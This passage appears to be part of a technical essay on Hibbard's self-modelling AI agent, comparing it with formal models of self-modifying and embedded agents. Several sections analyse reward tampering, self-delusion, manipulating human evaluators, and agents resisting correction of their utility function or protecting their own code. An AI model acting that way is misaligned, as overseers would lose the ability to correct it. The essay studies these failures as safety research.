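ρ(ovₜ(t+1) = r | h′ₜa) = Σₒ ρ(h′ₜa(o, r)) / Σₒ Σ(r′) ρ(h′ₜa(o, r′))

v(hₜa) = Σᵣ r · ρ(ovₜ(t+1) = r | h′ₜa)

aₜ₊₁ = argmaxₐ v(hₜa)

The first line is the same search for a program as before, but the program must now account for the recorded values as well as the observations. The second line gives the probability that the next recorded value will be r if the agent takes action a. The program assigns a probability to each pair of a next observation and a next value, and the agent adds up the probabilities of the pairs that contain r. For example, if the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 2) have probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, then the values 1 and 2 each have a probability of 0.5, and the expected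 value of the action is 1.5.

All of this is finitely computable, though the search takes as much computation as before. The agent compares only its possible next actions, and Hibbard concludes that the agent needs no assumption about its own later form.

### Valuing an upgrade

An agent deciding whether to buy faster hardware can look at what happened after earlier upgrades, even though it cannot work out what its faster self would do. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has averaged a utility of 0.4 per step with one processor, 0.5 with two and 0.6 with four. Over long windows, the recorded values are about 4, 5 and 6. A short program that adds 1 for each doubling fits all three values and predicts about 7 for eight processors. The program contains none of the decisions the agent would make with eight processors. It plays the same role as the relationship between search depth and playing strength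 in Hibbard's chess example.

The prediction is an extrapolation, so it can fail. The rule in this example would give a utility of 1.1 per step with 128 processors, although no utility can exceed 1. The agent would need data from larger machines, or a better theory, to find out where the gains level off.

### How far ahead the prediction reaches

The predicted value in step 4 has to cover the long-term future, because it replaces a value that full planning would compute over all later steps. The formulas do not seem to achieve this. Hibbard does not discuss the problem in either of his papers on the agent, so what follows is an inference from his definitions.

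The formula for ovₜ(i) covers only steps up to the present, but the agent has to predict ovₜ(t+1). For i = t + 1 the sum has no terms and the divisor is 1 − γ⁰ = 0, so the agent would literally be predicting 0/0. The obvious correction is to have it predict the value that it will record for the next step as soon as that step is over:

ovₜ₊₁(t+1) = discrete( u(hₜ₊₁) / (1 − γ) )

This is well defined, but it is just the next utility multiplied by a constant and rounded. An agent that predicted it accurately would, apart from rounding, always choose the action with the highest expected immediate utility. The 2014 version has the same problem, but it is harder to see because Hibbard's notation leaves out the date at which the window ends.

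Such an agent would turn down the upgrades it was designed to appreciate. Suppose the agent with four processors can go on earning 0.6 per step, or can spend one step installing eight processors, which gives a utility of 0.2 for that step and 0.7 per step from then on. The value recorded for the decision depends on how much of the aftermath the window includes:

| Steps in the window | Value after installing | Value without installing |
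|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.15 | 6 |
| 7 | 6.04 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.23 | 6 |
| no limit | 6.50 | 6 |

Installing the upgrade is the better choice, and the record shows this for any upgrade at least seven steps old. But an agent that correctly predicts the first entry it will make compares 2 with 6, so it does not install the upgrade.

The agent could still act as intended if its program did not account for windows getting shorter towards the present. With γ = 0.9, a window of 44 steps contains 99% of the total discount weight, so in a history of 1,000 steps, a program that treated every entry as a complete long-term value would be noticeably wrong only on the last 43. It would then predict a complete long-term value for the next action, which is what the agent needs.

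However, a program that models the shrinking window may do better than this one. It has to contain the rule and the date at which the record ends, and the date takes about 10 bits. If it predicts each of the last 43 values better by one bit, it saves 43 bits, which may be enough to offset the bits needed for both. With γ = 0.99, the affected stretch is 458 steps, so the potential saving is much larger. The program has no data from beyond the end of the record, so we can't be sure what it would predict for step t + 1, but the entries it has just fitted approach immediate utility. A more thorough search for programs could therefore make the agent more short-sighted.

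### Repairing the window

The simplest fix is to use a fixed-length window and record a value only when its window is complete. In the example with three utilities, a two-step window would give 0.667 for step 1 and 1.467 for step 2, and would leave step 3 blank until the fourth utility arrived. Every entry would then cover two steps, and so would a prediction for the next action.

*Compress and Control* (Veness, Bellemare and colleagues, 2014) used fixed windows at about the time Hibbard was developing his agent. Its method predicts the total undiscounted reward over the next m steps, and learns only from steps whose m rewards have all arrived. For each action and each possible total, it builds a model of the states in which that action led to that total. When the agent reaches a new state, the method applies Bayes' rule to these models to get a probability for each total. Veness and colleagues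 proved that the estimates converge to the true values if the policy stays fixed, the environment has finitely many states that all keep recurring, and the underlying models also converge. They also found the estimates accurate enough to choose actions well in Atari video games.

Leaving recent entries blank is awkward for an agent like Hibbard's, because its program predicts the enlarged history in order and the next entry it must predict would come right after several missing ones. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, solve this problem for AIQI, an agent that also predicts its own action values and chooses by one-step lookahead. AIQI computes discounted returns over a fixed window of H steps but writes them into the history only once every N steps, where N is at least H.

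Suppose H and N are both 4 and the agent is about to act at step 13. It uses a copy of the history with returns at steps 1, 5 and 9. The return for step 9 depends on the rewards from steps 9 to 12, which the agent has already received, so the next return in the pattern is the one for step 13. At step 14 the agent switches to a copy with returns at steps 2, 6 and 10. It therefore needs four predictors, which it uses in turn.

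Kim and Lee tested a practical version on biased rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a small grid, with windows of 4, 2 and 12 steps respectively. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that searches a tree of its own future actions. Their agent earned more reward in the same running time because it spends far less time on each decision. The limited running time favoured their agent, which doesn't search. MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

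With a fixed window, the agent ignores everything beyond the window and cannot learn from an action until the window ends. The window must be at least 44 steps long to leave out less than 1% of the discount weight when γ = 0.9, and at least 459 steps long when γ = 0.99.

The agent can avoid the wait by predicting the value of the future utilities it has not yet observed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends this for systems that train in short episodes but have to perform well indefinitely. The method adds the discounted predicted value of the last state to the rewards collected before the cut-off. In the three-utility example, suppose the agent predicts a value of 1.2 from step 4 onwards. The recorded values become 0.75 + 0.125 × 1.2 = 0.9 for step 1, 1.1 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.4 for step 2 and 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.6 for step 3, and no divisor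 is needed.

Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot this way, in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they instead gave a robot a fixed time limit and told it how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain extra distance. That is sensible just before a deadline, but if Hibbard's agent accurately predicted one-step windows, it would behave as though every step were the last.

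Predictions can introduce their own error, because the record no longer contains only what happened. An agent that overestimates its future will record the overestimate and then learn from it. This error should shrink as real utilities replace more of the prediction, but a fixed window does not introduce it.

### Comparison with the Atari player

Hibbard describes his agent as a formal counterpart of systems that learn values, such as DeepMind's Atari player. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value of each available action from the last four frames of a game. The player usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. It outperformed earlier learning systems on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

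Both agents learn values from experience and compare only the actions available now, but they learn from different targets. Hibbard's agent learns from the utilities that followed an action. After an action with reward r, Mnih and colleagues train the network towards this target:

r + γ · max(a′) Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the situation after the action, and Q is the network's estimate, computed with an earlier, frozen copy of its parameters. The target can be computed after one step, so the Atari player has no shrinking window. The target also includes a maximum over the next actions, which reintroduces part of the assumption behind full planning.

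The difference matters when damage affects the agent's choices. The earlier robot chooses at random once the hot room has damaged its processor. Its observed returns through the hot room average 8 points, so an agent that learns from complete returns will prefer the corridor, worth 10. An agent using the Atari player's rule would learn from the same data that the better of the robot's two actions still yields 1 at every step. Because the rule takes the maximum each time, the agent would value the hot room at 13, as full planning does. Pardo and colleagues' formula for estimating future rewards avoids this mistake because it uses the value of the policy the agent follows.

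The maximum has an advantage when the agent's past behaviour was poor. Observed returns from early play make good actions look bad, because the agent wasted the opportunities they created. The Atari player can instead value an old action by the best continuation it has discovered since. This is why Mnih and colleagues could keep a memory of a million past frames and train on random samples from it. Hibbard's agent would need to notice that it has improved and discount its early results.

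### Utility defined through the learned model

The formulas above take the utility function as given, but Hibbard wants to define it through the agent's learned model. He proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) to avoid self-delusion, where an agent tampers with its own observations to obtain more utility. For example, a cleaning robot that gets utility from images of a clean floor could hold a photograph of one in front of its camera. If its utility depended instead on the state of the floor in its model, the photograph would not increase its utility as long as the model still represented the floor as dirty. However, the designers would have to specify what to look for in the model before the robot had learned it, and the learned model might not contain anything that matches.

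This could make the self-modelling agent's calculations circular, because the recorded values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the agent selects the model to fit the recorded values. Hibbard avoids the circle by computing utilities from the model of an earlier time step, so each calculation needs only results that the agent already has. At step 100, for instance, the agent can assign utilities with the program it selected at step 99, calculate the recorded values from those utilities, and then select a new program that fits the values.

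The drawback is that the utilities lag behind the model. For example, if the program selected at step 100 is the first to represent a second room, the utilities at that step still leave the room out. Hibbard also notes that any learned model is approximate, so a utility function computed from it may differ from what the designers intended and lead to behaviour they did not want.

### Changes in the book

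In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adapts the agent to upgrades that change its body as well as its computing power. For example, a new arm allows new actions, and a new camera provides new observations. He gives the agent separate sets of actions Aᵢ and observations Oᵢ for each time step i. A rule maps each old action to a distinct action in the new set, and does the same for observations, so the agent can still use its earlier history after an upgrade.

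The book also replaces the single model of observations and values with a separate model for each, because the agent now has the option to act at random. Only the agent can access information about when it used this option, so the two models need different information about past actions. In the first version, the value model uses only actions and recorded values, which Hibbard compares to learning an Atari game from the scores without seeing the screen. In his second version, it also uses observations.

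The agent must choose an action before it sees the next observation, so it uses the environment model to predict the possible observations and averages the value model's predictions over them. Suppose the environment model gives a 70% chance that a door is open, and the value model predicts 6 if it is open and 2 if it is closed. The value of going to the door is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

Separating the models seems to weaken one of Hibbard's arguments. He expected the agent to learn about upgrades by observing other agents, because a single short program would explain both their improvements and its own. But the agent now selects its value model only for how well it predicts the agent's own values. Observations of other agents are inputs to this model, so a rule does not score higher for also explaining their success. The environment model may learn such a rule, but nothing in the design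 passes it on to the value model.

Hibbard suggests that designers could help the search for both models by adding ready-made functions to the programming language. When a program calls one of these functions, only the call counts towards the program's length. The functions could describe known physics or economics for the environment model, and include parts of the full-planning recursion for the model of values. The agent need not use them.

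### Forcing upgrades and damage during training

An agent that has never been upgraded has little reason to choose an upgrade, since its record contains no value for that action. Hibbard handles this by dividing the agent's life into three stages. In the first, the agent learns a model of its environment while other, safe agents supply the actions. In the second, the designers force upgrades, damage, acts of self-protection and random choices on it, so it can learn how each affects its values. It chooses all its own actions only in the third stage.

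Forced experience can still lead an agent to choose badly, because a recorded value depends on what the agent does afterwards. Kim and Lee give an example in which their own agent fails this way. In a task made up of short episodes, one opening action leads to a reward of 1 if the right actions follow throughout the episode, and to 0 otherwise. Any other opening leads to a smaller reward, say 0.3. The training data comes from another policy, which completes the right sequence only 15% of the time after the first kind of opening. The agent correctly learns that this opening has been worth 0.15 on average, so it chooses one that leads to 0.3, although it could earn 1 every time by completing the sequence itself.

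An upgrade could be undervalued in the same way if the designers kept forcing actions on the agent right after installing it. The recorded results would reflect their test schedule, and the agent might do much better with the new hardware if left alone. It would be safer to force the upgrade and then let the agent act freely until most of the discount weight has passed, which takes about 44 steps with γ = 0.9. Even then, the agent will at first use new hardware less well than it could after some practice. It can correct a low estimate in the third stage only if it tries a similar upgrade again.

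### Actions that change the evaluators

Hibbard's 2015 design defines the utility of a history as the rating that people would give it, according to the agent's model of them, so the agent could also increase utility by making people easier to please. To prevent this, the agent checks each past action by calculating the value of everything since then, first as people would have rated it just before the action, and then as people at each later step would rate it. If the later ratings are higher, the agent records a value of 0 for that action. Designers can apply this test to every later step separately, to the average difference, or to the trend over time. Under the strictest version, a single higher rating is enough, so teaching people to appreciate good music could receive a 0 just as drugging them could. The agent will avoid similar actions in future only if its program generalises correctly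 from the recorded zeros, because the rule does not block any action directly. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the program will do so, but thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability.

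## Checking what one-step lookahead assumes about the agent's later form

Hibbard writes that because his agent looks no further ahead than its possible next actions, there is "no assumption about the form of the agent in the future". He made this claim in 2014 and repeated it word for word in 2015. If he is right, the agent's rule for choosing actions will still be sound if the agent doubles its memory, loses an arm or moves to a new computer.

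Any forecast of later value depends on which agent will be acting by then and which utility function will score the results. Other definitions of self-changing agents state their assumptions about both explicitly in their formulas, so they are a useful comparison.

### Planning over changes to oneself

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard defines a planner that considers changes to itself explicitly, as a baseline for judging agents that evolve. After a history h, its policy π returns a pair ⟨a′, π′⟩, where a′ is the next action and π′ is the policy that takes over afterwards. Three equations define the best such agent, π*:

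v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′), where ⟨a′, π′⟩ = π(h)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

π*(h) = the pair ⟨a, π⟩ that maximises v(π, ha)

The agent can adopt any policy in a set Π, which must contain π*. The maximum appears in the third equation, where π* picks the best combination of action and successor. The first equation has no maximum because π has already fixed both.

Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 states that this agent never chooses to change its policy, given three premises:

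- The environment can reach the agent only through observations and actions.
- The agent has enough resources to compute the equations.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, π* hands over to a different policy π′. By the third premise, π′ must then do strictly better than π* would have. An average can be higher only if at least one of its terms is higher, so π′ must do better than π* at some next history h′. The utility of h′ and the discount are the same for both, so π′ must pick a better combination of action and successor at h′ than π* does. But π* picks the best combination at every history, so no such π′ exists.

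The agent therefore won't change its utility function or its discount factor. The result does not cover the environment model ρ, because the agent judges every successor with the ρ it has now. For example, an agent that believes a coin is fair expects no gain from a successor that always bets on heads, even if the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Hibbard therefore builds model improvement into the agent's definition. The agent improves its model by looking back over the history, and his self-modelling agent learns values the same way.

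The premises rule out situations where the agent needs faster hardware or the environment damages it, the same cases that led Hibbard to use self-models.

### Whose utility and whose policy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a self-modifying agent's behaviour depends heavily on how it values its modified self. In the paper's model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use from the next step onwards. Accidental changes also count as self-modification, such as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning does not, because an agent that learns by a fixed rule still follows a single policy from histories to actions.

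Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing an action:

Hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u_next(hao) + γ · V(π, hao)]

Ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u_now(hao) + γ · V(π, hao)]

Realistic: Q(ha) = E[u_now(hao) + γ · V(π_next, hao)]

E is the average over possible observations, and π is the policy being evaluated. The label "next" marks the utility function and the policy that the action installs. The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only the realistic agent takes into account the change in its behaviour.

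Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets its utility from winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent averages a utility of 0.5 per step. After the change, it would have no reason to play well, and its moves would average 0.1 by the original utility function. Suppose it can also make the change while playing a normal chess move, so the loss starts one step later.

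| Agent | Value of never changing | Value of changing now |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change to its utility function, and may then care only about surviving to enjoy it. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing normally whether or not it makes the change, so it might make it by accident. The realistic agent does not make it.

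Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so a successor that chose badly after any of them would have a lower expected value. This result holds however the agent breaks ties, while Hibbard's proposition holds only if ties go to the existing policy. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's proposition is also true of ignorant agents, so it doesn't show that an agent understands how a change would affect it.

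Their theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so the agent might adopt a successor that would behave terribly after an action the agent never takes. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and how.

Designers don't always want a realistic agent, either. A realistic agent resists people who try to correct its utility function. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its utility. If its designers intended its values to improve through learning, it may remove the learning, because it prefers a future self that shares its present values.

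### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Everitt and colleagues let only the agent make changes. Orseau and Ring had already given the environment access to the agent's program, at first read-only. Their 2011 paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, used a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit to compare how several kinds of agent would respond to a harmful change. The entry *simpleton gambit* on the discussion site LessWrong describes an offer that gives the agent a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but leaves it able to take only some default action afterwards. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was mistaken about the reward, it ends up with very little and can no longer do anything about it.

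Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, then let the environment write to the program as well. At every step, the environment returns an observation o together with the code c that the agent will run next. The value of an action is:

v(h, a) = Σ(o, c) ρ(o, c | ha) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history after the step, w is the weight for that point in time, and c(h′) is the action that the new code will select. Full planning would take a maximum over later actions where this formula uses c(h′). If an accident turns the agent into a program that repeats one action forever, the formula gives the value of doing so. The agent maximises only over its present action, as in one-step lookahead with a self-model. However, it needs a probability for every piece of code that the environment might return, and it runs on an imaginary device of unlimited speed.

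An agent with a correct formula can also lack good information. Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code, and an environment that deletes that code for one time step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later goes away.

They argue that a reward-maximising agent can end up behaving the same way if it can overwrite its own inputs. Such an agent can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so the only remaining threat to its score is that something will turn it into a different program.

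### When the environment computes the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, also removed the imaginary device. In this framework the environment runs the agent's program, holds its memory and produces each next version of it. The agent at time t is simply πₜ, meaning whatever code and memory make it up at that moment, and a history is a sequence of these versions. Its value is:

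V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The probability that the environment will produce πₜ next is ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁), and the weights γₜ for all the steps add up to 1. This formula contains no maximum. Maximisation happens only before the start, when someone picks the initial program π₁ with the highest value among those up to a certain length. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the process that defines the first program, such as a team of programmers, exercises genuine choice.

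One of their examples is a grid of cells that change according to simple rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a critical pattern in the patch stays intact. Suppose three steps count, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One initial program stays where it is and survives each step with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.729 = 0.84. Another moves to shelter in the first step, arrives intact with probability 0.8 and is then safe, so its value is 0.8 and staying put is better. But if the chance of surviving a step in the open were 0.85, the value of staying put would be only 0.76, and the programmers should choose shelter.

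The framework does not supply these probabilities, and Hibbard objects to it for this reason. He calls it elegant and agrees that it can express any way of embedding an agent in its environment. But he concludes that it can't be the basis of a solution, because it has no counterpart to his search for the most probable program, which turns a history into numerical predictions. Orseau and Ring themselves say that they "greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ is the universe we live in.

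The objection seems fair, though slightly too strong. For an earlier version of the formula, in which observations are still separate from the agent, Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture like AIXI's, weighted towards what we already know about the world. Someone could define a similar mixture over sequences of agent versions, but nobody could compute it, and the programmers would have to choose π₁ before the agent had any history to learn from. Orseau addressed the difficulty by saying "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013).

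An agent that reasons explicitly about its later versions can also go wrong for logical reasons. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future selves as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, naive reasoning lets such an agent put off an important task forever, roughly because each version leaves it to the next, trusting that it will get done.

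### What Hibbard's agent learns from its record

Compared with these definitions, Hibbard's claim is literally true, because his formula for the value of an action contains no later policy, no later utility function and no later set of actions. Unlike a planner, the agent doesn't have to assume that it will choose well, and it doesn't have to list the programs it might become. It also has some protection against endless postponement, because a history of postponed tasks and missing payoffs is evidence against the prediction that the next version will do the work.

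But the agent's later behaviour still affects the forecast, because every recorded value depends on what the agent went on to do as well as on how the world behaved. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the version of the agent that learns from human ratings is close to realistic. It scores each past action by the values people held just before that action, and it takes into account what the agent did afterwards. A realistic planner works out what a modified self would do, whereas Hibbard's agent expects things to go as they did before.

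The chess bug shows how this can fail if something changes the utility function. Suppose the agent used the bug during training, then played badly for at least 44 steps until its designers restored the original function. The agent recalculates its whole record at every step, so it now scores the episode by the original function and enters about 1.4 for the step at which it used the bug. It can learn from this to avoid the bug. If it had kept the entry it made under the changed function, that entry would be 10, and the agent would have a reason to use the bug again. If nobody restores the function, recalculation turns every entry into 10, and the agent can no longer use the record to choose between actions.

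Hibbard allows for legitimate changes in values. The same event may get a different rating later because people's values develop and the agent's model of people improves. Hibbard expects the agent's program to learn the procedure that produces these ratings, including its updates. He chose this design so that no step in the agent's definition would conflict with the actions the agent prefers, which addresses the worry that a realistic agent would stop its own values from developing. The design still relies on the procedure continuing to measure what the designers intended.

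### An upgrade that nobody has tried

The agent can extrapolate from its record for a familiar upgrade, but for a new kind of upgrade it must decide which past cases are relevant.

Suppose that several processor upgrades have each added about 1 to the agent's value, which is now 6, and the agent can now install a new type of chip. One program includes the rule that any installation adds 1, so it predicts 7. Another program, one bit longer, includes the rule that familiar parts add 1 but an unfamiliar part lowers the value to 2. Both programs fit the history equally well, because the agent has never installed an unfamiliar part.

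Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable program, so it compares 7 with 6 and installs the chip. An agent that used a mixture of the two programs would give them weights of 2/3 and 1/3, value the chip at 5.33 and decline it. Neither decision rests on evidence about the chip. One program is more probable only because it is one bit shorter, and that difference may depend on which programming language and built-in functions the designers chose.

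A realistic planner with enough computing power could do better here by working out how it would act with the new chip. The main attraction of Hibbard's agent is that it avoids this calculation, but it can then predict its later behaviour only from similar past situations.

An upgrade can also change how well the agent learns. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) finds that changes made to increase utility can erode the conditions for reliable learning. It also notes that proof-based designs such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, do not guarantee how well the modified agent will generalise. Hibbard's agent may have this problem, because the shrinking windows in its record could make it short-sighted once it searches more thoroughly. Ten upgrades could raise its recorded values before the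 eleventh made it short-sighted, and the record would show no sign of this beforehand.

Hibbard's rule for matching old actions to new ones doesn't settle which match is right when the agent's body changes. If a robot swaps its legs for wheels, someone has to decide whether "step forward" becomes "roll forward", and that decision determines which past values the robot applies to its new body. The rule also keeps every old action in the new set, so a robot that loses an arm still has the action of raising it and has to learn that the action does nothing.

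### An action that destroys the agent

Destruction is harder to learn about than a new upgrade, because the agent is no longer there to record what followed.

Suppose a delivery robot normally gets a utility of 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6 with γ = 0.9. Crossing a damaged bridge gives it 0.8 for one step, but one crossing in ten destroys it. If every step after its destruction counts as 0, a single crossing is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.66, which is less than 6, so the robot should stay off the bridge.

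About 12% of robots would survive 20 crossings. A survivor that made its crossings far apart has 20 entries near 0.8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2, so it prefers the bridge. More crossings won't correct the mistake, because any robot that is still learning has survived every crossing it made. A robot could learn about the danger by watching others fall, but only if its program connects their falls to its own values.

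Planners can represent this risk more easily. Orseau told MIRI that even an agent in the traditional framework can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs and so end its rewards, as long as the agent treats its body, apart from its brain, as part of the environment. Orseau and Ring's framework goes further because the utility function need not exist inside the agent, so it can still score the environment after the agent is gone.

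Hibbard's designers could supply the missing data by restoring a destroyed robot from a backup and entering a utility of 0 for each step it missed. But if they restore it after four missed steps, the fatal crossing is recorded as worth 0.8 + 0.9⁵ × 6 = 4.34, although a crossing that permanently destroys the robot is worth only 0.8. The average over all crossings is 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 4.34 = 6.01, and the robot still prefers the bridge. If they restored it after 44 missed steps, the average would be 5.67, which is close to the true value.

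Scoring a missed step as 0 penalises it because Hibbard's utilities run from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from every utility would not change the decisions of an indestructible agent. For the robot, however, a missed step would then score higher than a normal working step, which would make destruction attractive.

Even an agent that survives depends on its memory, which something else might alter. In the interview, Orseau said that an agent generally has trouble noticing such changes. Hibbard suggests a small secure memory holding keys that the agent can use to check the rest of its memory for tampering. The agent would then have to protect the secure memory.

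### What Hibbard concedes

Hibbard accepts that Proposition 8.1 does not carry over to his self-modelling agent. His book lists four conditions that the proof relies on, explains how the agent violates each one, and suggests what might reduce the damage:

| Condition in the proof | What the self-modelling agent does | Hibbard's response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises expected utility | It approximates, with limited data and resources | Estimate the errors, and wait until they are small before letting the agent act |
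| It values actions by recursion over its own policy | It learns values from past results | Systems such as the Atari player suggest that learned values can be accurate in practice |
| It meets the environment only through observations and actions | Its surroundings can alter it in other ways | Put significant resources into defending it |
| It never chooses at random | It has an option to act at random | It takes the option only when that has the highest expected value |

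The second row matters most for the claim about later form. Without the recursion, Hibbard can no longer use the argument that the agent will keep its goals. He instead needs the learned program to predict values accurately, and he hopes at most that it will be "probably approximately accurate". A true program exists in a finite universe, but its states would far outnumber the Planck times (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds each) in a trillion years. He therefore considers any convergence to the true program too slow to matter.

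Hibbard also fixes part of the agent's later form by design. The agent runs a core program, and none of its available actions should modify that program directly. It can add computers, sensors and limbs around the core, and built-in functions help it predict whether new hardware will compute reliably. It could still change the core indirectly, for instance by building another machine that operates on it. Hibbard says that no simple filter can exclude such actions, so the design must give the agent no motive to take them. The claim that the agent needs no assumption about what it will become therefore holds for the formula for choosing an action, but the design as a whole depends on the core program staying in control.

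Hibbard proposes to estimate the probability that the agent will depart from its design intention, and then to reduce it, instead of relying on a proof. His procedure measures errors in the environment model and the utility function before the agent starts to act. That seems a sensible test for the agent as built, but it is much less informative about the agent after several upgrades, when it may be working in conditions the designers never measured. They would have to repeat the estimate after each major change, and the agent may by then be harder to check.

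### Which assumptions remain

Hibbard's rule removes some of the planner's assumptions about the later agent and turns others into predictions from experience. A few remain as conditions that the rest of the design has to secure:

| Assumption about the later agent | Status under Hibbard's rule |
|---|---|
| It will take the best available action | Removed |
| It will have the same body and computing power | Removed |
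| The present agent can simulate its later policy | Removed |
| Actions will affect later values as they did before | Inductive |
| A new form will resemble one already observed | Inductive |
| Utility will keep its intended meaning | Remains |
| Someone will record values in a reliable memory | Remains |
| The core program will stay in charge | Remains |

The inductive assumptions can be wrong, but an agent that survives its mistakes can learn from them. A planner that expects to choose well after overheating will keep expecting to, whereas Hibbard's agent can change its forecast after a few bad results. Hibbard's agent can't correct itself this way if its utility function changes meaning, its record disappears or another program replaces the core, because each of these removes or distorts the data it needs to notice the mistake.

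## Predicting the agent's own actions instead of its values

Hibbard's agent predicts the value it will obtain without predicting what it will do. An agent can instead predict its later actions and calculate the value from them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, which learns one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour, and uses both to evaluate its current options.

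### How Self-AIXI chooses an action

Self-AIXI starts with a set of candidate environments, as AIXI does, and adds a set of candidate policies. Every candidate has a weight. At each step the agent does four things:

1. It adjusts the weight of each environment according to how well that environment predicted the latest observation and reward.
2. It adjusts the weight of each policy according to how well that policy predicted the agent's own latest action.
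3. For each action open now, it calculates the value of taking that action and then following each candidate policy in each candidate environment, and averages the results by weight.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

In symbols, let ν be a candidate environment with weight w(ν | h), and let π be a candidate policy with weight ω(π | h). The self-model ζ is the weighted average of the policies:

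ζ(a | h) = Σ(π) ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

After the agent takes action a, Bayes' rule gives each policy a new weight:

ω(π | ha) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

The environment weights follow the same rule, with observations in place of actions. If Q(π, ν, ha) is the value of taking a and then following π in ν, the agent chooses like this:

Q(ha) = Σ(π) ω(π | h) · Σ(ν) w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, ha)

next action = argmax(a) Q(ha)

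The agent maximises only in the last line, over the actions available now. The policy weights come from the history before a, so the agent does not treat an action it is merely considering as evidence about itself.

Catt and colleagues do not commit to a particular set of policies. The largest set they discuss contains every computable policy, which would make Self-AIXI incomputable, like AIXI.

### One update with two candidate policies

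Suppose a delivery robot starts each shift either at a loading bay or at the far end of the building. At the bay it can load a parcel, for a reward of 4, or idle, for a reward of 0. At the far end it can sweep the floor, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the shift, or walk to the bay and choose there.

The robot's self-model contains two candidate policies. At the bay, the "loader" loads with probability 0.9 and the "idler" loads with probability 0.1. The robot starts with a weight of 1/8 on the loader and 7/8 on the idler, so it predicts that it would load with probability 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

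On its first shift the robot starts at the far end. Walking to the bay is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it sweeps. On its second shift it starts at the bay, where loading is worth 4 and idling is worth nothing. It loads, although its self-model gave that only a 20% chance. The update multiplies the loader's weight by 0.9/0.2 and the idler's by 0.1/0.2:

| | Before loading | After loading once |
|---|---|---|
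| Weight of the loader | 0.125 | 0.5625 |
| Weight of the idler | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| Predicted chance of loading | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Value of walking to the bay | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Value of sweeping | 1 | 1 |
| Choice at the far end | sweep | walk |

The next time the robot starts at the far end, it walks to the bay and earns 4. If it had also been unsure at the start whether a parcel is worth 4 or 2, and had given both values equal weight, it would have averaged over four combinations of policy and environment. Walking would then have been worth 0.6 on the first shift.

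At the bay, the robot did better than its self-model predicted. In general, the rule does at least as well as predicted, because the best action value is never below the average of the action values. The choice then became data for the self-model, which raised the predicted value of reaching the bay and so improved the choice one step earlier. Catt and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as predicting its own small improvements. A full planner would have valued the bay at 4 from the start, so the robot lost 3 points on its first shift by relying on a self-model.

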